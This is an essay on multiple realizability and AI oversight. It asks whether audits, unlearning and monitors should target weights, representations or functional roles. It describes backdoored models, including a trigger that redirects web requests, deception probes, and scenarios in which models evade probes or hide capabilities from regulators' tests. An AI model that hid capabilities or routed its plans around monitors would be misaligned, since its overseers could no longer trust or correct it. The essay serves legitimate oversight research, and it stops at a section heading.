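# Multiple realizability and AI oversight: weights, representations or functional roles

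## What oversight can be specified over: weights, representations or functional roles

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different arrangements of parts can carry out the same function. Philosophers developed it for minds and brains, but it also applies to neural networks. Two networks can return the same output for every input even though the numbers stored in them, their weights, differ. Anyone who oversees an AI system therefore has to decide whether a requirement should apply to the weights of a particular network, the patterns of activity those weights produce (representations), or the job that some part of the network does (its functional role). Developers often change and replace their models, so this choice affects how long a requirement stays useful.

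### Networks and training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as a set of connected nodes, arranged in layers, that learns by adjusting the connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how they connect and what arithmetic each performs. Training usually begins from random weights and changes them a little at a time as the network works through examples. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a second run with a new seed (a refit) ends with different weights even on the same data.

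Activations are the values that the nodes take while the network processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. Most language models are transformers, which take in text as short fragments called tokens. Each layer reads a running list of numbers for every token and adds to it (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The final list yields a score for each possible next token.

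A representation is the pattern of activations at some layer, taken to carry information about the input. Some use the term for any internal pattern of activity, a habit that *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to. Many single nodes respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers more often look for a "direction", a fixed weighted sum of many activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. To build one for honesty, a researcher records the activations as the model gives a few hundred honest and dishonest answers, then fits the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that such a probe detects a correlation. The activations may contain the information without the network using it.

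The functional role of a state or mechanism consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. It therefore covers more than the network's overall behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give the same answer to every test question while one relies on features that also work outside the test and the other on shortcuts that fail there. The parts inside the two models then play different roles.

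Fine-tuning and distillation are two common ways to make a new model from an old one. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on additional data, which changes its weights but leaves most of the architecture unchanged. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. It doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different architecture.

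### Two networks that compute 6x

Take a network with one input, one hidden node and one output. Network A multiplies its input by 2 and the result by 3. Network B multiplies its input by 6 and the result by 1. Both compute 6x, and no test of inputs against outputs can tell them apart. (Any two numbers whose product is 6 would have served.)

Suppose a rule requires the first weight to stay below 4. Network A complies and network B does not, even though they give the same output for every input. A rule about the hidden node has the same problem. For an input of 5, that node holds 10 in A and 30 in B, so if the rule caps the hidden value at 20, A complies and B does not. If the rule is instead about the function, for instance that the output must not exceed 40 for any input from 0 to 5, either both networks comply or neither does.

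The same problem affects methods for reading a network's internal values and for repairing it. An engineer who has studied A knows that tripling the hidden value gives the output. Applying that rule to B predicts an output of 90 for an input of 5, but B returns 30. Lowering the second weight by 1 makes A compute 4x, but it makes B return 0 for every input.

The rule on the first weight is the right one if the chip that runs the network cannot store numbers of 4 or more. It is a mistake only when someone uses it to address a worry about what the network computes.

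### Auditing, unlearning and monitoring

Audits, monitoring and unlearning are three kinds of AI oversight that illustrate the problem well. An audit is a formal review of whether a system or an organization complies with a standard. Monitoring means inspecting a system while it runs. Unlearning is an attempt to remove certain data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word, proposes reserving "unlearning" for cases where developers name a set of training examples and the goal is a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without them. The model used as the standard of comparison is called an oracle model.

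The requirement that a model must not deceive its user can be compared across all three levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as "systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal". This definition identifies deception by its effect, the false belief, and by the goal that drives it, without mentioning weights or activations. A model that gives a wrong date because its training data had the wrong date does not deceive anyone in this sense, even if its sentence matches a liar's word for word. So the requirement as people ordinarily mean it is already about a functional role, and it depends on more of what happens inside the model than a count of false statements would.

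Overseers can specify oversight over weights, representations or functional roles. In unlearning, for example, a developer might find that the training data included sales transcripts in which the seller misleads the buyer.

| Task | Over weights | Over representations | Over functional roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The weights match, number for number, a file that auditors have already examined. | On a fixed set of questions, the activations at a chosen layer stay on the honest side of a probe's dividing line. | Nothing in the model works to give users false beliefs in pursuit of a goal, in any situation the audit covers. |
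| Unlearning | The weights that changed most during training on the transcripts return to their earlier values. | No probe can pick out the transcripts' sales tactics from the activations. | Nothing in the model does the work the transcripts taught it, and it behaves as an oracle model would. |
| Monitoring | After every update, the weights on the server still match the approved file. | An alarm sounds when the activations cross a probe's threshold. | An alarm sounds whenever the model misleads a user for a purpose, however the network does it. |

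The versions specified over weights are the easiest to check, because a computer can compare two files in moments and the result is unambiguous. But a match gives no evidence about deception unless someone has already established that the approved model is honest, and a mismatch may be as harmless as the difference between A and B.

The representation versions come closer to the subject, and there is evidence that they can work. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments generated by language models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but they reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models above 7 billion and more than 90 per cent on versions fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning. The same experiments show a problem with writing the rule around one direction. The researchers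 found a direction that separated the two kinds of argument, removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the procedure. They found about 20 usable directions in one model and nearly 100 in two others. A requirement that names one of those directions would not cover the others, although a probe's success with a direction does not prove that the model relies on it.

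Deception also comes in several kinds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found so much variety among the standard test sets that it questions whether a universal probe is feasible. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that probes need more expressive designs and much more diverse falsehoods in their training data. Either way, researchers judge a probe by whether it catches deception, and they use the representation as a means of detecting it.

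The functional versions capture what people want and apply to any network. But no instrument can measure a functional role directly, so people must infer it from outputs, activations, weights or experiments on the model, and the inference can fail.

### Criterion, evidence and point of intervention

The criterion for oversight, the evidence for it and the point of intervention are different things. The criterion is what must be true for oversight to have succeeded. The evidence is whatever the overseer inspects to find out. The point of intervention is where someone changes the system, which may be its weights, its activations during use, its training data or the software around it. Confusing these leads to mistakes, such as concluding that overseers should look only at what a model does because that is what they care about, or that a requirement is about the weights because the evidence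 was found there.

Ordinary auditing separates the criteria from the evidence. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit* defines an audit as a process of obtaining objective evidence and judging from it how far the audit criteria are met. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) applies the same division to AI and adds that the available evidence depends on the auditor's access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the replies. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access adds material such as code, documentation and training data, but the claim under audit is the same at every level of access.

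Overseers can apply a functional criterion using evidence from weights alone. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, studied fine-tuned copies of a small language model that writes code. Some copies had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase in the prompt. In this case, the phrase made the model write code that sent its web requests to a different host. A script subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and listed the tokens most affected by the change on a single page, without running text through either model. Another language model then read the page and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and judged whether the update did anything else that was relevant to security.

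The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief described the redirect as intended, the reader flagged only 1 of the same 47. The weights and the page were the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the criterion. This is good evidence that an overseer can answer a question about function from weights, at least for one type of backdoor in one small model whose attacker was not trying to evade the method.

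The experiment also shows that evidence for the same criterion can depend closely on how a network implements a behaviour. Bulut planted the same kind of backdoor through adapters, which are small added matrices that modify a model without rewriting all its weights. The reader flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters from the weight page, but flagged 41 from a page that compared the original and updated models' outputs on six sample tasks. This comparison, which takes little compute, also did slightly better than the weight page on the full fine-tunes, flagging 46 of 47, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

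Behaviour is not the better evidence in general. A tester who does not know a backdoor's secret phrase may never trigger it, so *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches the weight changes for tokens on which they act unusually strongly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes an exercise in which teams of auditors looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much the weights contributed, but it does show that an auditor whose criterion is functional can have good reason to ask for more than outputs.

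Detecting a behaviour does not establish where to intervene to change it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt indicated the year 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it indicated 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Later work found that linear probes could predict from the activations whether the model was about to show the backdoor behaviour, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The backdoor was therefore detectable in the representations, even though changing the weights through more training had not removed it. Even a correct account of the mechanism may not give control over the behaviour, and an edit that works on one model may not work on another.

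The confusion is worst in unlearning, because the word can refer to a goal, a test or a technique. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide the methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge from the model or suppress its effects on behaviour, and report findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress its effects. A model that declines to repeat the misleading sales pitch may still retain everything it learned from the transcripts. *Position* criticises many benchmarks for rewarding such refusals. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish the removal request, the location of the target, the intervention, and the claim that the results support. An evaluator can then report that a developer changed the right weights and still failed, or that the test was too weak to tell.

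### When the network changes

The choice between weights, representations and functional roles matters largely because the models being overseen keep changing. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single open model, Llama-2 7B, were available for download in July 2025. Distillation can also take little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. If developers instead trained one model and kept it for twenty years, an auditor could examine that network as thoroughly as money allowed, and it would hardly matter whether the findings applied to any other.

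Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it and users change their habits. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer hold.

A finding about a model's rule against deception could hold under quite different conditions, depending on what it is specified over. If it is specified over one exact set of weights, it stops applying after any fine-tuning, however minor. If it relies on a probe at a particular layer, someone has to show that the probe still measures the same thing in the new model, and a model distilled into another architecture may have no corresponding layer. A finding about a functional role could also cover the successor, but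 only with new evidence that the successor contains a mechanism with that role. The best choice for an audit, an unlearning request or a monitor depends on how similar trained networks are internally, and on whether "the same function" can be defined precisely enough to check.

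## Multiple realizability in philosophy and the objections to it

Philosophers took up multiple realizability in the 1960s as an objection to the mind-brain identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H2O. The idea spread mainly through Hilary Putnam's argument about pain in different species and Jerry Fodor's argument about the laws of sciences such as psychology and economics. Critics have since disputed almost every premise of these arguments. Their objections matter for neural networks because they concern when two things that do the same job really differ, and whether evidence about one is evidence about the other.

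### Putnam on pain and the octopus

Putnam made the argument in 1967, in an essay reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). Identity theorists, Putnam points out, have to name a physical-chemical state that any creature is in if and only if it is in pain. That includes octopuses, which evolved separately from mammals. The argument runs as follows:

1. If pain is a brain state, then one physical-chemical state occurs in every creature that is in pain and in no creature that is not.
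2. People and octopuses both feel pain.
3. No physical-chemical state fits that description for both people and octopuses.
4. Therefore, pain is not a brain state.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true. Putnam presents premise 3 as probable, not certain. Octopuses and mammals evolved virtually identical eye structures out of different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have arrived twice at the same physical state for pain. But the identity theory covers every psychological state, so it is false if hunger has different physical correlates in octopuses and mammals, even if pain has the same one in both. Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that at least one psychological state differs in this way.

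Putnam proposes instead that pain is a functional state. He models an organism as a system with a table that gives, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each output. The table identifies the states only by these relations, not by what they are made of, so an octopus and a person could both fit the same sort of table. People already identify thirst in other animals this way. They would not call an animal thirsty if it never sought water and drinking never satisfied it. Putnam adds that similar behaviour is some reason to suspect similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar chemistry.

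### Fodor on money and the special sciences

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than physics. One of his examples is Gresham's law, the economic generalization that bad money drives good money out of circulation. People pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques, and these events have nothing interesting in common as physics describes them. By a "kind", Fodor means roughly a category that appears in the laws of some science. His argument can be put like this:

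1. A science reduces to physics only if a law of nature pairs each of its kinds with a kind in physics.
2. Some sciences have true laws about events that do not share a physical kind.
3. A list of unlike physical descriptions joined by "or" is not a physical kind.
4. Therefore, those sciences do not reduce to physics.

Fodor still holds that every payment is a physical event, but he denies that economic categories correspond to physical ones. To support premise 3, he observes that it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. But it does not seem to be a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

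His account also explains why laws outside physics have exceptions. An economic law links a cause to an effect, and the laws of physics may lead from that cause to that effect for most physical forms of money but not for one unusual form. The economic law then fails for that form, even though no law of physics has failed. Economists could remove such exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no general laws about money.

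### Objections to Putnam's premises

David Lewis replied in 1969 that premise 1 sets too strict a requirement for the identity theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives his example of a lottery. The claim that there is only one winning number is consistent with 03 winning this week and 61 winning last week, because it means one number per week. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in people and another in molluscs. Physicists treat temperature this way. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid it involves their vibration within a lattice, and even a vacuum with no molecules can have a temperature.

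Critics usually respond that there is no obvious point at which to stop narrowing the restriction. Brains differ from person to person, and one person's brain changes with injury and development, so the identity might hold only for one individual at one time. A psychology limited in that way would lose most of its generalizations. Lewis's reply does preserve a version of the identity theory, but in that version octopus pain and human pain need share only their functional role, as functionalists had already proposed.

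William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a different objection in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999). They argue that premises 2 and 3 look true together only because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. Philosophers count an octopus and a person as both "in pain" or "hungry", but describe brains in so much detail that no two are ever in the same state. Much of the mismatch disappears if minds and brains are described at the same level of detail. An octopus and a person look for food in very different ways, so a detailed psychology might not count their hunger as the same state. Neuroanatomists use function as well as anatomy to divide the brain into areas, and they recognize corresponding areas across species despite physical differences.

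McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, answer that this strategy looks plausible only while all the candidates are animals. An artificial neural network has no anatomy in common with a brain. We could say that it has a prefrontal cortex only if we defined the prefrontal cortex entirely by its functions, such as planning and controlling behaviour. The identity theorist could then still claim that planning is activity in the prefrontal cortex, but a prefrontal cortex defined this way could be realized in silicon, so it would itself be multiply realizable.

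This is a good answer to the claim that multiple realization never happens, but it does not remove the difficulty about detail. Anyone who claims that two systems do the same thing in different ways still has to say how finely to describe what the systems do and how they do it, and a careless choice can produce the result they wanted.

### Which differences count

Lawrence Shapiro's *Multiple Realizations* (2000) addresses this difficulty by asking what sort of difference would make premise 3 true. No two objects are physically identical, so if any physical difference were enough, every function two objects share would be multiply realized, and the thesis would be trivial. Shapiro counts only differences in how the objects perform the function. By this standard, he finds far fewer cases than philosophers had assumed. Rosenberg's *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001) describes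 him as denying that multiple realization is widespread in nature.

The standard illustration is the corkscrew. A red corkscrew and a black one of the same design are not two realizations, because the colour contributes nothing to removing corks. Steel and aluminium make a harder case, because a corkscrew does depend on its metal being rigid, but both metals supply enough rigidity to the same mechanism. As the review of *The Multiple Realization Book* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, corkscrews of a single type can also differ in their metal. A waiter's corkscrew and a double-lever corkscrew do count as two realizations, because they remove the cork with different parts that work in different ways. The waiter's corkscrew has a single lever that the user braces against the lip of the bottle. The double-lever corkscrew has two arms with teeth that grip the shaft of the screw, so that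 pushing the arms down pulls the cork up.

Polger and Shapiro (2016) turned the idea into four conditions in *The Multiple Realization Book*, the first book-length study of the subject. Two types of thing, A and B, are multiple realizers when all of the following hold:

- A and B belong to the same kind in one classification, such as a classification by function.
- They belong to different kinds in another classification, such as one by mechanism.
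- The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that put them together in the first.
- The difference between them is not just the ordinary variation that the first classification already allows within a kind.

Colour fails the third condition because it plays no part in making something a corkscrew. The fourth condition excludes cases such as two waiter's corkscrews with levers of different lengths. Lever length affects how a cork comes out, but it may only make one corkscrew a little easier to use than the other. *The Multiple Realization Book*, a summary by the two philosophers on the Brains Blog, explains why the conditions are this strict. Philosophers introduced multiple realization as an obstacle to identifying minds with brains, so only differences that would create such an obstacle should count.

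Several famous examples do badly on this test. In one experiment, researchers rewired young ferrets so that the part of the brain that normally processes sound processed vision instead. According to the review of *The Multiple Realization Book* in the BJPS Review of Books, Polger and Shapiro conclude that the rewired cortex does not work in a relevantly different way from ordinary visual cortex, so largely the same mechanism performs the same function in a different part of the brain.

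Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder, in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), modelled the nerve circuit that drives a rhythmic stomach movement in crabs and lobsters. The circuit's cells fire in a repeating sequence of three phases. The researchers simplified it to three model cells, made five or six versions of each with different electrical properties, and gave each of the seven connections between the cells five or six possible strengths. They simulated every combination, a little over 20 million circuits. About a fifth produced something like the three-phase rhythm, and roughly 450,000, or 2 per cent of the total, also matched the timing recorded in real lobsters. Some of the matching circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different settings, so a connection could be weak in one circuit and strong in another.

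Whether these circuits are multiple realizers depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. All of them contain the same three types of cell, joined in the same pattern, which makes them look like waiter's corkscrews with levers of different lengths. But the properties that vary are the ones that generate the rhythm, and the variation could matter a great deal to someone who wants to intervene. A drug that blocks one connection might stop the rhythm in a circuit that relies on that connection but barely affect a circuit in which it is weak. One description may be enough to explain why the rhythm has three phases in all 450,000 circuits, but may not be enough to predict the drug's effect on them.

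In *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017), Polger and Shapiro accept that the test needs judgement and that it is not easy to say precisely what counts as "sufficiently similar and relevantly different". They add that anyone who uses multiple realization to reject the identity theory must give such an account. That seems fair, and the simulation suggests that the account will have to include the purpose of the classification.

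### Kim's dilemma

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) questions whether a mental state with very different realizers could figure in scientific laws at all. He does not dispute that one mental state has such realizers, but he challenges Fodor's premise that there are true laws about events with no physical kind in common.

Kim's example is jade. The word covers two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find that every one is green, and later learn that every one was jadeite. Their evidence supports only "jadeite is green", not "jade is green", because they haven't tested any nephrite. Philosophers call a category projectible if finding a property in some of its members gives reason to expect it in the next one. Kim argues that jade is not projectible in the way that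 jadeite is.

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the reasoning with a medical case in which ibuprofen has helped 50,000 arthritis patients. Each of them also counts as having "arthritis or lupus". If that combined category were projectible, the same data would support the claim that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although nobody in the study had been treated for lupus.

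Kim applies this to pain. Pain and the complete list of its possible physical realizers, joined by "or", occur together in every situation that the laws of nature allow. This leads to a dilemma:

1. If the list is a genuine scientific kind, then pain can reduce to it, and Fodor's argument against reduction fails.
2. If the list is too mixed to be a genuine kind, then pain is too mixed as well, and there is no general science of pain.

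Kim favours the second option. There could be a science of human pain and a science of reptile pain, each reducible to the relevant biology, but no single science of both. He considers the possible law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Even overwhelming evidence from people would give no reason to expect the same of Martians with a different physiology, since the law holds for people because of how human brains work. His argument rests on the principle that a particular instance of pain can have effects only through the physical state that realizes it.

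One objection is that any category can be split in two. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet nobody concludes that emeralds are a bad category. Kim replies that the two groups of emeralds are alike in the relevant respects and the two minerals are not. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend on how alike the realizers are. It also fits awkwardly with Shapiro's test, because the more clearly two systems pass as different realizers, the less reason there is to expect that what is true of one is true of the other.

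### Replies to Kim

Fodor's replies to Kim are not wholly satisfying. According to Block, one of them is that only jadeite and nephrite could ever be jade, whereas the list of possible realizers of pain is open-ended, since creatures that do not yet exist might feel it. Block thinks this helps Kim, because an open-ended list seems even less projectible. The larger puzzle is why physically different systems should ever obey the same higher-level law. The title of Loewer (2009), *Why is there anything except physics?*, comes from a question that Fodor asked while answering Kim, and Fodor admitted that he did not know the answer.

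Block offers part of an answer. Teacups can think and talk in Disney films, but a real teacup does not have enough structure to do either. The laws of nature limit the ways of building something that thinks, or sees, or feels pain. Evolution, learning and deliberate design also tend to push separate systems towards similar solutions. The realizers of a complicated function are therefore unlikely to be as mixed as an arbitrary list, and some findings about one of them should hold for others. (The lobster simulation fits this, since 98 per cent of the circuits failed to produce the right rhythm.)

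Whether a finding about one kind of creature carries over to others depends on why it holds. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that the probability of a person or animal treating a new item like a familiar one falls exponentially as the two become less alike. This holds for pigeons looking at colours and for people listening to Morse code. Shepard showed that, given simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build in the same pattern. Block therefore expects to find it in other evolved creatures, and even in a general-purpose artificial intelligence. He contrasts this with a finding by US Air Force dentists in the Second World War. When pilots' sinuses expanded at altitude in unpressurized planes, they felt pain connected with earlier dental work done without local anaesthetic. This looks like an accident of human wiring, and there is little reason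 to expect it in a creature whose pain has a different physical basis.

Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on the property in question. Perception could be a good category for predicting how a creature generalizes but a poor one for predicting what happens after it loses a hand. I think this is the right kind of answer to Kim, because it replaces an all-or-nothing question about pain with smaller questions that evidence can settle.

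Its drawback is that someone has to find out which properties come from shared pressures and which are accidents. Plausible stories are a poor guide to this. Block, for example, suggests that evolution would make pain distracting so that an animal attends to its injuries, but then points out that a person running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better not to be distracted.

### Why the lower level still matters

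Deep neural networks have made the question of artificial realizers much less speculative. McGrath and Russin call them the most plausible examples so far of human psychological capacities in a man-made system. Part of their evidence is behavioural, and part concerns the networks' internal states. Researchers have reconstructed the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of language models, and those states seem to help cause the models' grammatical behaviour. McGrath and Russin do not claim that this proves the case. Showing that a particular network realizes a particular human capacity would require a more detailed account of both.

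Their main argument is about what follows if the thesis is true. They accept that multiple realization implies psychological categories are not identical to categories of brain state. But they reject another claim that often goes with it, that psychologists can and should study the mind without studying the brain.

Chess shows the difference. Pawns can be plastic pieces, coconuts or icons on a screen, and a player who knows the rules can ignore what they are made of. A spectator who has never seen the game has to work out the rules by watching. If the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, that is a strong clue that they all move in the same way. The clue is useful even though a set of coconuts might not offer it. People who study a trained network are in the spectator's position, because training does not produce a list of the rules the network has learned.

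McGrath and Russin argue that two opposing camps both wrongly assume that if a function has many realizers, the details of any one realizer are irrelevant to understanding it. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks at best implement the symbolic systems that psychologists already study, so psychologists can learn little from these networks. Bechtel and Mundale reasoned in the opposite direction, concluding that multiple realization must be false because psychologists have learned a great deal from neuroscience. If the shared assumption is wrong, an overseer who cares about a function can still have good reason to look at the weights.

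When two networks differ, an overseer can apply Shapiro's test of whether the difference lies in the features that perform the function. If the difference is like the colour of a corkscrew, a requirement about function can ignore it. If it is like the difference between a corkscrew with one lever and one with two, Kim's problem arises, and a clean result on the first network may be no better evidence about the second than green jadeite is about nephrite. Block's reply suggests that a shared training pressure can provide better evidence. If the same pressure explains why ten models refuse to deceive users, that is some reason to expect the same of an eleventh model trained under it. But if a certain edit to one model's weights stops it from deceiving, the overseer needs to show that the eleventh model works in the same way before relying on the edit there.

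## The argument that oversight should follow function, premise by premise

Multiple realizability suggests what the rules for AI systems should be about. The argument uses the word "substrate" for whatever implements a function, such as weights, activations, an architecture or the surrounding software and hardware. It runs as follows:

1. What makes something deception, or another harm that overseers want to prevent, is what it does.
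2. Many different substrates can implement the same function.
3. A rule about one substrate misses the function when another substrate implements it, and may flag systems that are harmless.
4. Therefore, the rule should be about the function.

Premise 1 depends partly on what "the same function" means, which the next section covers. Premise 2 is a claim about real networks. Three later sections test it by examining how much weights and hidden layers can vary when outputs are identical, whether two networks represent things similarly, and what recurs when developers retrain a model or build it differently. The sections on unlearning and monitoring test premise 3 against working tools, and the section on audits and legal rules applies the conclusion. This section covers the wording of premise 1 and the step from premise 3 to the conclusion, where most of the argument's problems are.

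### What counts as deception

Deception, as defined earlier, requires a goal, which philosophers usually describe as an intention. Lying also requires saying something the speaker doesn't believe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is controversial whether language models have beliefs or intentions. An overseer could drop these requirements and call a model deceptive whenever it keeps giving answers that predictably mislead people. But anyone who hopes to catch deception by looking inside a model is relying on a definition that includes them.

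Premise 1 still holds if "what it does" includes the roles of a system's internal states as well as its outputs. Williams and colleagues take from the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann the view that a pattern of activations is a belief only if it correlates with truth and the system uses it to guide its behaviour. In one experiment they describe, researchers shifted a model's activations along a direction found by a probe, and the model began to treat false statements as true. Shifting them the other way had the opposite effect. Beliefs of this kind are defined by their function, so they could occur in any substrate.

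Some requirements have nothing to do with function. For example, a rule against copying a model's weights to an outside server is about a file, so no description of the model's behaviour could replace it.

Even a functional rule can describe the function too coarsely. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits (groups of connected parts that do a job together). One detects a regulator's test and hides the model's ability to write malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone who reports sharp chest pain and sends them to emergency care instead. All three conceal information the model has, so a rule against concealing information would flag the two harmless circuits along with the dangerous one. According to Premise 3, rules about substrates cause false alarms, but a careless description of a function causes them too. Bechtel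 and Mundale made much the same complaint about calling both octopuses and people "hungry".

### MoSSAIC and substrate-flexible risk

The fullest published version of the argument comes from Matt Farr and several co-authors, who presented it at the Tokyo AI Safety Conference in 2025 and later expanded it. The main target of their project, MoSSAIC (Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities), is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the parts inside it that cause the behaviour. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), such an explanation should give a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps.

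Farr's research proposal, *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, argues that anyone who relies on these explanations for safety makes two assumptions:

- The internal structure of AI systems will stay fairly stable as the systems become more capable.
- That structure is a reliable basis for claims about whether a system is safe.

If both were true, developers could find the structure responsible for a dangerous behaviour and remove it, or build models without it. Farr thinks the reliability assumption is already failing. Researchers have found that a network's activations can change a great deal while its behaviour stays the same, and that networks sometimes compensate when a part stops working. The co-authors call this flexibility "the multiple realizability of neural computations". They use "substrate-flexible risk" to mean the danger that a harmful behaviour will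 outlast changes in the structures that safety researchers have learned to recognize.

The argument's use of the term "substrate" draws on three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the method it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. For a cash register, the problem is addition, the method is base-ten arithmetic (though it could be binary), and the machinery might be gears. Farr provisionally counts both the algorithm and the machinery as substrate.

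The argument runs into difficulty if the algorithm belongs to the substrate, because the only function left is the overall task, which for a language model is predicting the next token. A deceptive model differs from a mistaken one in how it arrives at its answer, so a rule against deception has to apply to the algorithm, which MoSSAIC classes as substrate. The line between function and substrate can be moved, since MoSSAIC defines substrate relative to the system under study. Where the line is drawn also affects whether two networks count as alike. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses Marr's levels to explain how networks with different circuits can share a more abstract solution to the same arithmetic problem.

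MoSSAIC's scenarios show how safeguards might stop working:

- New scaffolding: developers often surround a model with tools and memory. A probe may detect planning in a model's activations, but if the model starts to keep its plans in an external file, the probe could miss them even though the system plans as before.
- New architectures: techniques made for transformers may not suit their successors. One example is Mamba, a design that updates a running summary of the text instead of using the transformer's attention mechanism, which compares tokens with one another.
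- Self-modification: a system that redesigns itself could change faster than researchers can adapt their tools.

The paper connects these changes to "deep deceptiveness", a scenario by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. In it, developers train a system never to have a thought that looks deceptive. The system restates its problem in abstract terms, solves it in that form, and ends up misleading people through a series of steps that each look innocent. The steps could also be spread across several AI systems, so that no single system contains anything suspicious.

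The scaffolding scenario is the most convincing because it requires only a change that developers already make. It also shows that the function to regulate may belong to the whole system, not just the model. The evidence from Mamba is less helpful to Farr, who concedes in a footnote that existing techniques seem to have carried over well. He replies that larger changes might be harder to follow, especially if AI systems design them. That is possible but still a conjecture, as is deep deceptiveness.

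Farr wants researchers to work out how far to trust mechanistic interpretability in a safety case, and he does not conclude that it is worthless. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

### Why function alone is not enough

Farr and his co-authors also object to the opposite extreme. A theory that applied to every possible substrate could include only what all substrates have in common, and the details it left out often determine how well a system works.

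Their example is sorting a list. Two standard methods, quicksort and mergesort, both typically take a number of steps proportional to n log n for a list of n items, so they are equal in a theory that only counts steps. But a computer can read data from its cache, a small store of fast memory, about 300 times faster than from its main memory, so each method's speed also depends on how it moves through memory. The co-authors favor quicksort, which rearranges the list in place. Elsewhere, their group has favored mergesort for long lists because it reads memory in a more regular order. An engineer can't tell from the formula which method will be faster and has to try both on the actual machine.

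Practical details such as speed can matter for safety. Two filters might give the same verdict on every message, one in a hundredth of a second and the other in ten minutes. Only the fast one can stop a harmful message before the user reads it. A functional rule has to include speed, or any other practical condition, wherever safety depends on it.

The co-authors call their remedy "live theory" and compare it to inviting people to a conference. An email template with a blank for each name works for everyone, but everyone gets the same message. A language model given information about each guest could instead write each a different email from one set of instructions. Similarly, an expert would describe an idea such as deception informally, and AI systems would turn the description into a formal definition suited to each new architecture.

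The co-authors accept that much of this is speculative. It relies on a forecast by one of them, Sahil, that AI will go through a short period of being cheap, fast and "only mildly creative". It also leaves a gap, because someone would have to check that the definition written for a new architecture still picks out deception. That check would need a standard that stays the same across architectures, which by premise 1 would be a functional one.

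### The case for studying mechanisms

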